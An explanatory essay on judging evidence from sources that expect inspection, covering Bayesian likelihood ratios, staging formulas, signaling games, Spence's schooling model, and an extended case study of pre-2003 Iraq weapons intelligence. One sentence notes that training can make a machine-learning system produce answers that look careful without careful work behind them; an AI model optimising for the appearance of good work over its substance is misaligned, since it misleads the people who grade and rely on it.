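# Judging evidence from a source that expects to be inspected

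## When a source can prepare for being inspected

A strategic source is a person, organisation, animal or machine whose evidence depends partly on how others will read it. Examples include a restaurant that scrubs its kitchen because the hygiene inspector is coming, a job applicant who writes her own CV, and an army that moves at night because enemy aircraft search the roads by day. Economists, biologists, sociologists and political scientists have all studied what such evidence is worth, using different terms for the same few ideas.

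The reader is whoever draws a conclusion from the evidence. The hidden state is what the reader wants to know but cannot observe, such as whether a kitchen is clean on an ordinary Tuesday. The trace is what the reader observes instead, such as a certificate, a test score, a remark or an action, and the source is whoever or whatever produced it. Readers rely on traces because testing a quality directly is often too difficult or too dangerous, as *Notes on signaling theory*, a text from the MIT Media Lab, explains. For example, a bird uses the markings on a butterfly's wings to judge whether it is poisonous before biting it.

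Economists call the source the "sender", the reader the "receiver" and the hidden state the "type". *Signaling Games* (Sobel 2007), a survey of the theory, begins with three everyday signals that are not equally easy to manipulate: a framed degree in a doctor's office, a celebrity's endorsement of a cosmetic, and a telephone message from an old friend. A doctor who misrepresents her credentials risks large penalties. The celebrity has probably taken money for the endorsement and may not even use the product. Leaving a message takes almost no effort, and the friend can say whatever he likes in it.

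### What a pass is worth

The standard tool for weighing a trace is Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability for revising a belief in the light of evidence. Its handiest form uses odds. If a reader thinks a kitchen is as likely to be clean as dirty, the odds that it is clean are 1 to 1. If only one kitchen in ten is clean, they are 1 to 9. Revising the belief then takes a single multiplication:

odds after seeing the trace = odds before seeing it × likelihood ratio

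The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. Suppose clean kitchens pass an inspection 90% of the time and dirty ones pass 10% of the time. A pass then has a likelihood ratio of 90/10, or 9. A reader who started with odds of 1 to 1 that a kitchen is clean ends at 9 to 1, a probability of 90%. A reader who started at 1 to 9 ends at 1 to 1, so even after a pass the kitchen is as likely to be dirty as clean. A fail has a ratio of 10/90, or one ninth, so it divides the odds by 9.

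An ordinary calculation uses rates measured on past cases and assumes that they still hold. This is usually safe for a thermometer or a blood test, but for a kitchen it depends on what the restaurant knows. Suppose the inspectors measured their pass rates, 90% for clean kitchens and 10% for dirty ones, on surprise visits, and the city then publishes the checklist and the date of each visit. Dirty kitchens clean up for the day, and their pass rate climbs to 45%. The certificate looks the same, but its likelihood ratio has dropped from 9 to 2, so a reader who starts from even odds should now be only 67% confident that a certified kitchen is clean. If dirty kitchens learn to pass as often as clean ones, the ratio falls to 1 and the certificate provides no evidence.

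So the calculation with the old figures assumes that the trace would have looked the same if nobody were going to read it. Bayes' rule is still correct, but the reader has applied it to figures from kitchens that did not prepare. Clean kitchens can prepare too, but this changes the ratio much less. Raising their pass rate from 90% to 99% raises the ratio from 9 to 9.9, whereas raising the dirty kitchens' pass rate from 10% to 20% lowers it from 9 to 4.5.

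The economists' version builds this in from the start. In Sobel's model the reader begins with a probability π(t) for each type t of sender, and μ(t, s) is the probability that a sender of type t sends the signal s. With only two types, good and bad, the reader's odds after seeing s are:

[π(good) / π(bad)] × [μ(good, s) / μ(bad, s)]

This is Bayes' rule again, with the likelihood ratio in the right-hand bracket. But μ is the sender's strategy, so the sender chooses the figures that a statistician would normally look up in a table of past results. If every type chooses the same signal (a "pooling" equilibrium), the ratio is 1 and the reader learns nothing. If each type chooses a different signal (a "separating" equilibrium), the signal fully reveals the type, and other equilibria are partly revealing. In equilibrium, the reader's beliefs must also match what senders really do, so the reader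 discounts correctly and loses information without being systematically wrong. Real readers often have no up-to-date figures, so they can lose the information and be fooled as well. A short formula shows how much weight a pass keeps, depending on how many bad sources stage one.

### Four reasons why a trace misleads

Traces can point the wrong way when nobody has prepared anything, and the cure depends on the cause.

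Noise is the simplest case. A cook in a spotless kitchen might drop a tray of raw chicken just as the inspector walks in, or a filthy kitchen might happen to look respectable that day. Such errors go in both directions, so they average out over many visits. A constant bias remains however many visits the inspector makes. If the inspector's thermometer reads two degrees too warm, for example, every fridge looks worse than it is. Comparing it once with an accurate thermometer shows how much to subtract, and the same correction applies to all later readings.

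Selection without intention is harder to spot. The traditional analysis in philosophy counts something as deception only if the deceiver means to cause a false belief. Fallis and Lewis, in *Toward a Formal Analysis of Deceptive Signaling*, object that this rules out much of the deception in the animal kingdom, where fireflies and butterflies have evolved to mislead predators or prey. For example, birds may learn to avoid the wing pattern of a poisonous butterfly species. Harmless butterflies that happen to look a little like the poisonous ones then get eaten less and leave more offspring, and after enough generations the whole harmless species has the pattern. The birds' habit of avoiding the pattern produced this false trace without any butterfly planning it.

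Training a machine-learning system can have the same result. If graders reward answers that look careful, training strengthens whatever made those answers look careful, whether or not the work behind them was careful.

The remaining case is deliberate staging, where a source produces a trace because of how someone will read it. When the Allies landed in Normandy in June 1944, the German high command mistook the landing for a feint and kept expecting the real invasion at Calais. The Allies encouraged this mistake by dropping two bombs at Calais for every one in Normandy, even after the landing had begun, and nineteen German divisions stayed where they were. A German officer who counted the bombs more carefully would only have become more confident that the real invasion was coming at Calais.

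A reader can distinguish noise, faulty instruments, selection and staging by checking which way the errors lean and whether they change when the reader interprets the evidence by a different rule. Noise has no consistent direction, while the faulty thermometer leans one way, but for nobody's benefit and regardless of how the inspector uses the number. Selected and staged traces both lean towards the interpretation that benefits the source, and they shift when the reader's rule shifts. Selection can only respond to inspections that have already happened, usually many times, so a new kind of check tends to catch a selected source unprepared. A source with intentions can prepare for an inspection that nobody has carried out before, as long as it can guess what the inspector will look at.

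### Three conditions for staging

Staging a trace takes effort, and most traces aren't worth that effort to anyone. Suspicion is warranted when three conditions hold together: the source has a stake in how the trace will be read, can foresee that reading, and can alter the trace without too much effort.

The Chinese army that entered Korea in the autumn of 1950 met all of these conditions. It wanted tactical surprise and knew that American aircraft were looking for it. Concealment was harsh but feasible. The troops hid men, animals and equipment during the day, and a unit that had to march in daylight was under orders to freeze when a plane appeared. Officers were authorized to shoot any man who moved. Vast numbers of soldiers got into position without aerial reconnaissance finding them, so the empty countryside that the pilots saw was weak evidence that no troops were there.

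The conditions fit into one inequality. Let G be what the source gains from a favourable reading, p the chance that anyone will read the trace, and C the cost of altering it, including penalties. The source has reason to stage the trace when p × G is greater than C. A restaurant that would lose £20,000 from a bad report, and puts the chance of an inspection this month at 5%, has reason to spend up to £1,000 on looking clean. The reader rarely has these figures, but rough estimates are often enough, because if any one condition clearly fails, the reader can go back to the ordinary likelihood ratio.

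A source's stake depends on what it gains from each conclusion the reader might reach, and whether it would want the same conclusion whatever the truth was. A stake in a correct reading does no harm. A patient who tells her physiotherapist that she cannot lift her arm above the shoulder wants the right treatment, so the physiotherapist can treat the remark as ordinary evidence. If she says the same thing to an insurer that pays by degree of disability, the insurer has to weigh it differently, because she would gain from being believed even if she could lift her arm.

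Evidence from a source can become unreliable even if the source's interests diverge from the inspector's only some of the time. The biologist John Maynard Smith described an animal that begs a relative for food. When the animal is starving, both want it to have the food. When it is merely hungry, it still wants the food, but the relative would rather keep it. If animals also beg when merely hungry, the relative cannot tell which ones are starving, and a starving animal can no longer convince the relative by begging.

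Whether a source could prepare depends partly on whether it expected, when it made the trace, that someone would read it, and for what purpose. It also depends on whether the source could work out the reader's rule from a published checklist or earlier cases. A source that can recognise an inspection in progress doesn't need to know the date in advance. The software in Volkswagen's diesel cars, for example, detected the laboratory emissions test. An expectation of being inspected matters even if it is mistaken, because someone who wrongly thinks a camera is running will still perform for it.

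Suppose a historian wants to know when the grain harvest came in during the 1780s and finds a miller's account book with the date and size of every delivery. The miller may well have altered the quantities, since the tax collector could ask to see them, but he could not have foreseen that a historian would use his records to study the weather. Unless the tax also depended on the dates, the historian can treat them as ordinary evidence, which may still contain mistakes, while staying suspicious of the quantities. The conditions apply to a particular trace under a particular reading, so the same account book can meet them for the dates and fail them for the quantities.

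Selection can prepare a source for inspection even if the source, like a butterfly, foresees nothing. Whether it does depends on whether readers have applied the same rule to the source's ancestors often enough to shape it.

If the hidden facts were bad, what would the source have had to do to produce the same evidence, and how much would it have had to spend, risk, or give up of what it was trying to gain? Sobel's doctor has a stake in her patients' opinion and knows that they look at the diplomas on her wall. But the penalties for forgery are so large that patients can reasonably assume the degree is real. The diploma shows only that she holds that degree. She can leave other diplomas in a drawer, and knowing where and when she studied does not prove that she is a good doctor.

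### Goffman, Jervis and the index that stops working

The sociologist Erving Goffman coined the term "strategic interaction" for this kind of situation, according to Jaworski's *Erving Goffman as Sorcerer's Apprentice* (2019), a study of Goffman's dealings with the economist and strategist Thomas Schelling. Jaworski describes a three-day conference in California in 1964 where Goffman discussed the idea with an audience that included nuclear strategists associated with the RAND Corporation, an American defence research institute. Goffman told them that strategic interaction is distinguished by how much each party's fate depends on the other, since one side's action can transform the other's whole situation.

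The speaker also distinguished between words, deeds and moves, and insisted that a faked move is not communication. Several people in the room objected, and Jaworski calls this part of the talk "more pedantic than profound". That seems a little harsh. A statement reminds its hearer that whoever made it may have a motive. A faked action works best when the observer doesn't notice that it was meant for anyone, which is why bombing Calais could deceive in a way that an announcement about Calais could not.

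Daniel Ellsberg, who had been an analyst at RAND and later leaked the Pentagon Papers, raised a better objection. He asked why analysts should start, as Goffman proposed, "with pure strategy between implacable, ungovernable, dishonest enemies" and work back from there. A reader who assumes an implacable enemy will discard the patient's remark and the miller's dates along with the staged evidence. Readers can decide when Goffman's starting point is right by checking for stake, foresight and cost.

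"Expression Games", the first essay in Goffman's *Strategic Interaction* (1969), describes a sequence of moves between an observer and a subject. At first the subject behaves without thinking about being watched, and the observer takes the behaviour at face value. Then the subject realises that someone is watching and begins to control what shows. The observer looks for ways around the control, and the subject prepares for those too. Someone who still uses a likelihood ratio of 9 once the kitchens have seen the checklist is taking behaviour at face value after the subject has had a chance to control it.

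The political scientist Robert Jervis extended the problem to diplomacy in *The Logic of Images in International Relations* (1970). According to Snyder's 2000 profile *Robert Jervis*, Jervis applied Goffman's work on how people present themselves to Schelling's questions about threats and bargaining. He distinguished signals from indices. A signal is an easily given indication of what a state intends, such as a diplomatic assurance. An index is evidence of how the state will behave that would take too great a sacrifice to fake, or that is too much a part of what the state is to be faked.

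Snyder equates the pair with what are now called "cheap talk" and "costly signals". The match is close but not exact, because an index may not be meant for anybody. A worker who takes a degree to impress employers is sending a costly signal, and she means them to see it. But the length of a country's railway lines shows how fast it could move an army to the border, even though the engineers may have laid them only to carry coal.

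Jervis also examined how states manipulate indices. An index has weight because the reader believes that its link to a hidden fact is hard to break. Once the source knows which index the reader relies on, breaking that link can be worth the effort. An air force at war has few bombs to waste, so a German analyst had reason to treat bombing as an index of where the Allies meant to land. The Allies could foresee that reasoning, and they bombed Calais as well because protecting the invasion mattered more to them than saving bombs. The analyst would have done better with evidence that the Allies did not know he had, or with something that they could not have faked at Calais without giving up the landing in Normandy.

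## Estimating how much a possibly staged trace still proves

A reader who suspects staging seldom knows whether this particular source has staged the trace, but can estimate the likelihood ratio without knowing. The estimate uses the rate at which bad sources produce the trace, which the reader can work out from three rougher figures.

Let m be the probability that a bad source stages the trace, s the probability that staging succeeds, and f the rate at which bad sources pass without any staging. A bad source can then pass in two ways. Either it leaves things as they are and gets lucky, or it prepares and the preparation works. Adding the two gives:

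P(pass given bad) = (1 − m)f + ms

In the kitchen example, clean kitchens still pass 90% of the time, and dirty ones that make no effort pass 10% of the time (f = 0.1). This time only one kitchen in ten is dirty, and dirty ones that scrub for the inspector pass as often as clean ones (s = 0.9). If no dirty kitchen scrubs, a pass has a ratio of 9, as before. It raises the odds that a kitchen is clean from 9:1 to 81:1, so the chance that it is dirty falls from 10% to 1.2%. If half of the dirty kitchens scrub, their pass rate is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.5. The ratio drops to 1.8, and a kitchen that passes still has a 5.8% chance of being dirty. If they all scrub, a pass proves nothing and the chance stays at 10%.

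| Share of dirty kitchens that scrub (m) | Pass rate of dirty kitchens | Ratio of a pass, towards "clean" | Chance of dirty after a pass | Ratio of a fail, towards "dirty" | Chance of dirty after a fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 9 | 1.2% | 9 | 50% |
| 0.1 | 18% | 5 | 2.2% | 8.2 | 48% |
| 0.25 | 30% | 3 | 3.6% | 7 | 44% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 1.8 | 5.8% | 5 | 36% |
| 0.75 | 70% | 1.3 | 8.0% | 3 | 25% |
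| 1 | 90% | 1 | 10% | 1 | 10% |

Even a little staging greatly weakens the evidence. If one dirty kitchen in ten scrubs for the inspection, the ratio falls from 9 to 5. If the other nine scrubbed too, it would fall only by the same amount again. The first few have such a large effect because unprepared dirty kitchens rarely pass, so even a few scrubbers nearly double the number of dirty kitchens with a certificate.

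### Sharper tests and repeated passes

Suppose the city buys a much better test, one that an unprepared dirty kitchen passes only once in a million attempts. Without staging, a pass would have a ratio of 900,000. But if half of the dirty kitchens still scrub and scrubbing still works 90% of the time, 45% of dirty kitchens pass and the ratio is 2. A better test can only shrink the term (1 − m)f toward zero, so the ratio cannot exceed 0.9/(ms). With s at 0.9, that limit is 10 if one bad source in ten stages and 100 if one in a hundred does. The figure of 900,000 is roughly right only if far fewer than one dirty kitchen in a million would scrub for an inspection.

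An inspector with money to spend should therefore consider s and m before f. In the example, a perfect test raises the ratio from 1.8 to 2, while keeping the old test but making scrubbing work half as often (s = 0.45) raises it to 3.3.

Ten passes in a row look overwhelming. Multiplying a ratio of 9 by itself ten times gives about 3.5 billion. However, the multiplication is valid only if each pass is independent of the others once the state of the kitchen is fixed, and a restaurant that has a cleaning crew on call for inspection days will call it every time. If each dirty restaurant either always stages or never does, the ratio after n passes is:

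0.9ⁿ / [(1 − m)fⁿ + msⁿ]

At m = 0.5 this comes to 1.8 after one pass, 1.98 after two and 2.00 after ten. The first pass rules out most of the dirty kitchens that don't scrub, and the second rules out nearly all the rest. The dirty kitchens that remain are nearly all scrubbed ones, which are as likely to pass as clean ones, so further passes leave the chance of dirt at 5.3%.

Repeated passes are stronger evidence if the choice to stage is random each time. If every dirty restaurant tossed a coin before each inspection to decide whether to scrub, ten passes would have a ratio of about 357. Repeated passes are also stronger evidence if staged kitchens fail more often than clean ones. With s at 0.7, ten passes have a ratio of about 25 even when the stagers stage every time, because few of them pass all ten inspections.

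The same arithmetic applies to ten reports from one informant. If he made up the first, he probably made up the others too, so the ten together are little better evidence than one.

### What a bad result is still worth

Staging weakens a fail much less than a pass, because scrubbing lets some dirty kitchens pass but doesn't make clean ones more likely to fail. If half of the dirty kitchens are scrubbed, 50% of dirty kitchens fail, against 10% of clean ones. A fail is therefore five times as likely for a dirty kitchen as for a clean one, and it raises the chance that a kitchen is dirty from 10% to 36%.

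This protection disappears if nearly every bad source stages successfully, as the last row of the table shows. It can even reverse. If all dirty kitchens scrub and 99% of them pass, clean kitchens fail ten times as often as dirty ones, so a fail becomes evidence of an honest kitchen that didn't prepare.

A failed test is also weaker evidence if good sources have a reason to look bad. A patient in an insurance examination who can lift her arm may pretend she can't. A government that has given up its weapons but wants its neighbours to keep fearing them has a similar reason to fail an inspection. In such cases, the formula for staging has to be applied to the good sources' fail rate. If half of the good sources stage a fail, and staging works 90% of the time, good sources fail at a rate of 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.9, or 50%. Bad sources that don't stage fail 90% of the time, so a fail is only 1.8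 times as likely from a bad source as from a good one.

### Choosing a range for m

A bad source has reason to stage evidence when it expects to gain more than it loses by doing so, so m is roughly the share of bad sources that have such a reason and have thought of staging. A reader can sometimes measure m. Suppose 82% of kitchens pass surprise visits and 86% pass announced ones. A tenth of kitchens are dirty, and scrubbing raises a dirty kitchen's chance of passing by 80 percentage points. The four-point gap then implies that m is 0.04/(0.1 × 0.8), or 0.5. A gap that small could also come from chance, or from clean kitchens tidying up, so the estimate should be a range around 0.5.

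Without such figures, the share of bad sources already caught staging in similar circumstances gives a low end for m, since some will have gone undetected. The share that had both a motive and an opportunity gives a high end. The reader can then check whether the decision changes within that range. A school that will only hire a caterer with less than a 5% chance of being dirty can accept a pass as long as m is below about 0.41. If its range for m runs from 0.1 to 0.3, the school can accept the pass without refining the estimate. If the range runs from 0.2 to 0.7, the decision depends on where m falls, and the school needs other evidence about the caterer rather than more argument about m.

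A reader who needs a single number for a single trace should average the values of m, not the ratios. If m is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.7, the average is 0.4 and the ratio is 2.1. Averaging the two ratios, 5 and 1.4, would give 3.2, which is too high.

The value of m for an inspection can change, because it depends on what the reader will do with the result. Suppose that scrubbing costs dirty kitchens anywhere from almost nothing to £2,000, with the costs spread evenly. If a bad result goes into a file and costs the restaurant £500 in follow-up visits, raising the chance of a pass by 80 percentage points is worth £400, so a fifth of dirty kitchens will scrub and a pass has a ratio of 3.5. If the city posts the result on the door, and a bad one costs £2,000 in lost business, scrubbing is worth £1,600, so four fifths will scrub and the ratio falls to 1.2, even with the same checklist. A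 staging rate measured in a pilot with unpublished results is therefore too low for the published version, although staging may become less common again if diners learn to give the notice less weight.

### Discounting too much

Readers can also be too suspicious. A reader who assumes by default that every bad source stages the trace will discard a ratio of 5 when the true m is 0.1, and will leave honest sources no way to show that they are honest.

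Counting a favourable trace against the source is a worse mistake. Staging lowers the likelihood ratio of a pass towards 1, and at 1 the reader should ignore the pass. The ratio falls below 1 only if bad sources pass more often than good ones, which the reader would have to show separately. For example, if someone would deny an accusation whether or not it was true, the reader should disregard the denial rather than treat it as a confession.

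A short proof rules out the most extreme version of this mistake, where every possible observation supports the same suspicion. Let H be any hypothesis and E any trace that may or may not turn up. By the ordinary rules of probability:

P(H) = P(E) × P(H given E) + P(not E) × P(H given not E)

So the belief held before looking is a weighted average of the two beliefs that the reader might hold afterwards. An average cannot lie below both of the numbers that go into it, or above both. If finding the trace would lower the probability of H, not finding it must raise it, and the other way round. Since P(E) and P(not E) add up to 1, the equation can be rearranged:

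P(E) × [P(H given E) − P(H)] = P(not E) × [P(H) − P(H given not E)]

The rise in probability after a fail and the drop after a pass must be equal once each is multiplied by its chance of happening. In the kitchen example with m at 0.5, a fail has a probability of 14% and raises the chance of dirt by 25.7 percentage points. A pass has a probability of 86% and lowers it by 4.2 points, so both products are about 3.6 points.

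An expected result can therefore change a belief only slightly, while a surprising one can change it a lot. But opposite results of the same test cannot both be evidence of concealment.

### Iraq's weapons before 2003

In October 2002 the American intelligence agencies judged in a joint estimate that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme, had biological weapons and mobile plants for making them, and probably held up to 500 tons of chemical weapons. After the United States and Britain invaded the following March, the Iraq Survey Group under Charles Duelfer searched the country. It found no such stockpiles and no sign that Iraq had tried to revive its nuclear programme after 1991. The Robb-Silberman commission (2005), which President Bush appointed to find out how the agencies had gone so wrong, concluded in its *Case Study* of Iraq that about the only thing they had got right was the excessive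 range of Iraq's missiles.

The analysts had good reason to begin with a high prior. Iraq had used chemical weapons in its war with Iran, and it had hidden a nuclear programme so well that its scale astonished the same agencies after the 1991 Gulf War. It had also never properly accounted for stocks it admitted having had. The commission did not blame analysts for starting from the hypothesis that Iraq still had weapons, but it criticized them for letting the hypothesis harden into a presumption, so that they began to demand proof that the weapons did not exist.

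Robert Jervis studied the same failure for the CIA and later published his account in *Why Intelligence Fails* (2010). He argues that the agencies assumed Iraq was deceiving them and never asked what they would expect to see if the weapons were absent rather than hidden. He cites a CIA memo about the supposed mobile laboratories. UN inspectors had searched for years without finding them, and the memo's writers took this to "indicate they are well hidden".

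That inference is partly right. Suppose an analyst starts with a 40% chance that Iraq has well-hidden weapons, which no search will find, a 40% chance that it has badly hidden ones, which each search has a one in ten chance of finding, and a 20% chance that it has none. Ten searches then find nothing. The chance of well-hidden weapons rises to 54%, the chance of badly hidden ones falls to 19%, and the chance of no weapons rises to 27%. The analyst should now think well-hidden weapons more likely than before, but the chance that Iraq has any weapons at all has fallen from 80% to 73%. These figures are invented, but whenever a find would raise the probability of weapons, finding none must lower it, at least slightly.

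The agencies misread Iraq's attitude to inspections in a similar way. When Iraq obstructed the inspectors in the 1990s, analysts took this as a sign that it was hiding something. When it let them back in during 2002, analysts judged that it did so partly because it was confident it could hide things from them. They also thought Saddam Hussein wanted to avoid an invasion, and either explanation might have been true. But if obstruction is evidence of weapons, cooperation must be some evidence against them.

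Iraq's explanations could not lower anyone's suspicion. In 2001 the agencies learned that Iraq was trying to buy high-strength aluminium tubes, and most of them believed the tubes were for uranium enrichment centrifuges. Iraq said they were for rockets. It would have said the same if it had a secret nuclear programme, so the statement should have been given a likelihood ratio of about 1. Analysts called it a "cover story" and made it part of the case for centrifuges, although the tubes had exactly the same dimensions and material as those in rockets Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996. Likewise, when satellite images from 2001 contradicted an informant's description of a mobile weapons plant, analysts attributed the discrepancy to Iraqi deception.

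CIA nuclear analysts told the commission that only specific information from a very well-placed and reliable human source could have persuaded them that Iraq was not rebuilding its programme. Several human sources did say before the war that Iraq had no such weapons, but intelligence officers tended to dismiss this as disinformation. Those sources may not have been well placed, but if officers assumed that any denial was disinformation, they would have dismissed a well-placed source too.

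Some of the evidence that seemed to confirm that the weapons existed had a ratio close to 1 for more ordinary reasons. The agencies emphasized that Iraq bought the tubes through intermediaries. But as Jervis notes, UN sanctions also barred Iraq from importing such tubes for conventional weapons, and it often used front companies even for legitimate goods. Iraq would therefore have bought the tubes secretly whatever they were for.

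Repetition also made the evidence look stronger than it was. Nearly all the information about mobile biological weapons plants came from one Iraqi informant, code-named Curveball, who had invented it. CIA reports usually didn't make clear whether similar reports came from several people or from one person several times, and foreign services shared material without naming the source. The commission warned that this can produce false corroboration. It also found that Curveball's false reports had affected judgments about chemical weapons. A senior chemical weapons analyst said that he and his colleagues had been starting to think Iraq had no large chemical weapons programme, until Curveball's reports on biological weapons made them reconsider. Their confidence about chemical weapons then looked like a separate finding, although much of it depended on those same reports.

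### Why Iraq acted as if it had something to hide

Iraq destroyed its undeclared weapons in the summer of 1991, after UN inspections were more thorough than Saddam had expected. He told only a few people, and the regime kept no proper record of the destruction to show inspectors later.

According to the Iraq Survey Group's *Regime Strategic Intent* (2004), Saddam believed that chemical weapons had stopped Iranian ground offensives in the 1980s and deterred the American-led coalition from going beyond the liberation of Kuwait in 1991. He now needed UN inspectors to believe that he had disarmed, so that sanctions would be lifted, but he needed Iran to doubt it. Duelfer testified that the main aim of this deliberate ambiguity was to deter Iran, according to RFE/RL, the American-funded broadcaster. The survey group's findings, which the British Iraq Inquiry quotes, also describe Saddam as wanting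 to end sanctions while preserving the ability to rebuild the weapons later.

Saddam's bluff also convinced his own senior officers. They were surprised when he told them in December 2002 that Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction, and some still believed he was keeping a reserve for the final battle. One American human source came close to the explanation before the war, saying that Iraq would never admit to having no weapons because in the Middle East that would be suicide.

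Some of the suspicious behaviour was not meant for Iran. Jervis mentions Saddam's fear that unlimited inspections would let the Americans locate and kill him. Iraqi scientists could not account for some missing anthrax because they had dumped it near one of Saddam's palaces and were afraid to tell him. None of this was staged, but an inspector asking about the anthrax would have heard the same evasive answers.

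Even disclosure made Iraq look worse. After Hussein Kamil, who had run the weapons programmes, defected in 1995, Iraq released a mass of documents it had been concealing. A later CIA review, which the National Security Archive (2012) obtained and published, treats this as part of the misunderstanding. According to excerpts in Time, the reviewers believed that Iraq had by then changed course towards disclosure and better cooperation, but that its old pattern of "cheat and retreat" made inspectors and analysts unwilling to accept its new claims. The inspectors' past experience was evidence of how often Iraq had lied, but a poor guide to how it would behave once it had less to lie about.

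### What the analysts could reasonably have concluded

The obstruction was the strongest argument that Iraq had weapons, and the staging formula, applied in reverse, shows how much it could reasonably raise an analyst's belief. Suppose a country with weapons obstructs inspectors 90% of the time, and one without them only 10% of the time. Obstruction then has a ratio of 9, which raises an analyst's belief in the weapons from 80% to 97%. But suppose there is also an even chance that a disarmed Saddam would want to look armed, or have some other reason to keep inspectors out, and would then obstruct them 90% of the time. The ratio falls to 1.8, and the analyst ends at 88%. Adding the ten failed searches from the earlier example lowers this to 83%. An analyst who allowed for the bluff would still have thought that Iraq probably had weapons, but with about a one in six chance that it had none.

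Jervis reaches a similar verdict. He believes that even without errors of method, analysts would and should have judged that Saddam seemed to be pursuing these weapons and probably had some. But they should have said so with much less certainty, and made plain how little of the case came from direct evidence and how much came from what seemed plausible given Iraq's past. The actual estimate expressed high confidence that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons.

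The commission was harsher but did not dispute the likely answer. It accepted that imaginative analysis would probably not have led to the truth, and that even a source in Saddam's inner circle might not have been enough. But it could not excuse the agencies for failing, in twelve years, to produce a single paper examining whether Saddam might have destroyed his weapons. In effect, they had set the chance of a bluff at zero without discussing it.

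Much can be said in the analysts' defense. Other countries' services, and most of the inspectors, reached the same general conclusion from different scraps of information. Duelfer, quoted in PBS NewsHour's *Iraq Report Shows Saddam Had No WMD* (2004), pointed out that the analysts had to make difficult decisions without enough "ground truth", since the United States had very few sources inside Iraq. Saddam's policy also made little sense, because his bluff could not stop an American invasion and helped bring one about. Jervis adds that giving weight to plausibility usually works. If the intercepted orders to remove all traces of banned weapons had come from Canadian bases, everyone would rightly have read them differently.

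Hindsight also makes the inquiries unfair in one respect. Jervis (2017) observes in *The mother of all post-mortems* that if the invading troops had found weapons, few people would have cared that the agencies had overstated their certainty or relied on bad sources. The reasoning would have been just as poor. But the unfairness of hindsight excuses the agencies' conclusion more than their refusal to let any evidence count against it. They could have asked what a real programme would have needed and whether anyone had seen it. Jervis notes, for example, that there was little sign of Iraq looking for centrifuge parts other than the tubes, and that nobody had seen the safety measures that mobile biological laboratories would have required.

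In the last month before the war, Iraq did cooperate with the inspectors, and they still found no weapons programmes. Better access makes a search more likely to find whatever is there, so these failures to find anything should have counted for more than the earlier ones, although no number of inspections could have proved that Iraq had disarmed. Neither the American nor the British intelligence agencies revised their estimates. Jervis suspects that American intelligence officers had realised by the end of 2002 that the war would happen whatever they said, and had stopped working seriously on the question. He calls this a conjecture, and says the Iraq affair itself shows that a plausible idea can be false.

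## Asking what the trace would have cost to fake

The share of bad sources that stage a trace depends largely on what staging would cost them. If it would cost more than they could gain, a reader can put m near zero without having caught or counted any deceivers. In *Job Market Signaling* (1973), the economist Michael Spence worked out when this is possible, using the example of workers who go to school to impress employers.

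### Spence's schooling model

An employer cannot tell two groups of applicants apart. Each of the less able would produce work worth 1, and each of the more able would produce work worth 2. The employer is willing to pay each applicant what their work is worth, so every applicant has a reason to claim their work is worth 2. The claim is cheap talk, since it costs nothing to make and the employer cannot check it before hiring.

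Applicants can also go to school. Spence assumes that reaching schooling level y costs a less able worker y and a more able one y/2, in the same units as wages. The cost includes time and mental strain as well as fees, so it can be lower for people who learn easily. To isolate the signal, he also assumes that schooling doesn't make workers more productive.

Now let the employer pay 2 to anyone who has reached a required level y*, and 1 to everyone else. Nobody gains by stopping partway or going further, so each applicant either skips school for a wage of 1 or reaches y* for a wage of 2. The choice comes down to two inequalities:

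- The less able stay out of school if 1 > 2 − y*, which means that y* must be above 1.
- The more able go to school if 2 − y*/2 > 1, which means that y* must be below 2.

If the required level is 1.5, for example, a less able worker who went to school would be left with 0.5, which is less than the 1 he can have without it. A more able worker would be left with 1.25, so he goes. The employer then finds that everyone with schooling produces 2 and everyone without it produces 1, and has no reason to change the pay scale. This is a separating equilibrium, in which schooling reveals ability perfectly and the employer doesn't have to trust anyone.

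The arrangement is wasteful. A required level of 1.9 sorts workers no better than one of 1.1, and it costs the more able workers more. If half the applicants are able, signalling leaves everyone worse off. Without it, the employer pays everyone the average, 1.5. With it, the less able earn only 1. The more able earn 2 but spend more than 0.5 of it on schooling, because y* must be above 1, which leaves them with less than 1.5. The more able can gain from signalling only if they are a minority, because the average wage would then be well below 2.

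Schooling can also be costly and reveal nothing. Suppose the employer treats anyone with less than 0.4 units of schooling as worth 1, and anyone else as average, worth 1.5. Both groups then go to school, because after its cost a less able worker is left with 1.1 and a more able one with 1.3, while skipping it leaves either with 1. The employer learns nothing from schooling in this pooling equilibrium. Spence points out that this can happen even if schooling costs both groups the same. Employers can therefore keep a job requirement for years without learning anything from it about the people who meet it.

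### How separation collapses

The prices 1 and 1/2 were only an example. If a unit of schooling costs the less able a₁ and the more able a₂, the same two inequalities give:

1/a₁ < y* < 1/a₂

| Cost of a unit for the less able | Cost of a unit for the more able | Required levels that separate them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 to 2 |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.67 to 2 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | none |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 2 to 4 |
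| 0 | 0 | none |

If the cost halves for everyone, as in the fourth row, the signal still works as long as the employer can require twice as much schooling. If the cost falls only for the less able, the range of workable schooling requirements shrinks, and it disappears once the cost is the same for both groups. If schooling costs nothing, no requirement is high enough to keep anyone out.

The required level of education also has to be available. Spence notes that if schools offered only courses of one unit or three, neither would separate the more able from the less able under his original costs. One unit wouldn't keep the less able out, and three would cost the more able more than the extra wage.

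Separation usually fails partially before it fails completely. Suppose the required level is 1.5, half the applicants are able, and cram schools cut the cost of schooling for the less able from 1 to 0.6 a unit. Reaching the required level now costs a less able applicant 0.9 and would raise his wage by 1, so some of them enrol. This lowers the average productivity of graduates, so the employer pays them less. The less able stop gaining from enrolment once the graduate wage has fallen to 1.9, when about one in nine of them has enrolled. A diploma then has a likelihood ratio of 9, whereas no less able applicant had one before the cram schools opened. The employer could restore full separation by raising the requirement to 1.8.

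Economists call the general requirement the single-crossing condition. As Sobel states it, if a lower type of sender is indifferent between a lower signal and a higher one, given the response each brings, every higher type must strictly prefer the higher signal. This holds for Spence's workers because each extra unit of schooling is less burdensome for the more able.

### The handicap principle

Biologists reached a similar idea while trying to explain traits like the peacock's tail. The tail makes him easier for predators to catch, so natural selection ought to have shortened it. In *Mate Selection—A Selection for a Handicap* (1975), Amotz Zahavi proposed that females prefer the tail because it is a burden. A male who has survived despite a large tail has passed a test that a weaker male would have failed, so a female who chooses him gets a better father for her young. Zahavi later extended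 this "handicap principle" to animal signals in general.

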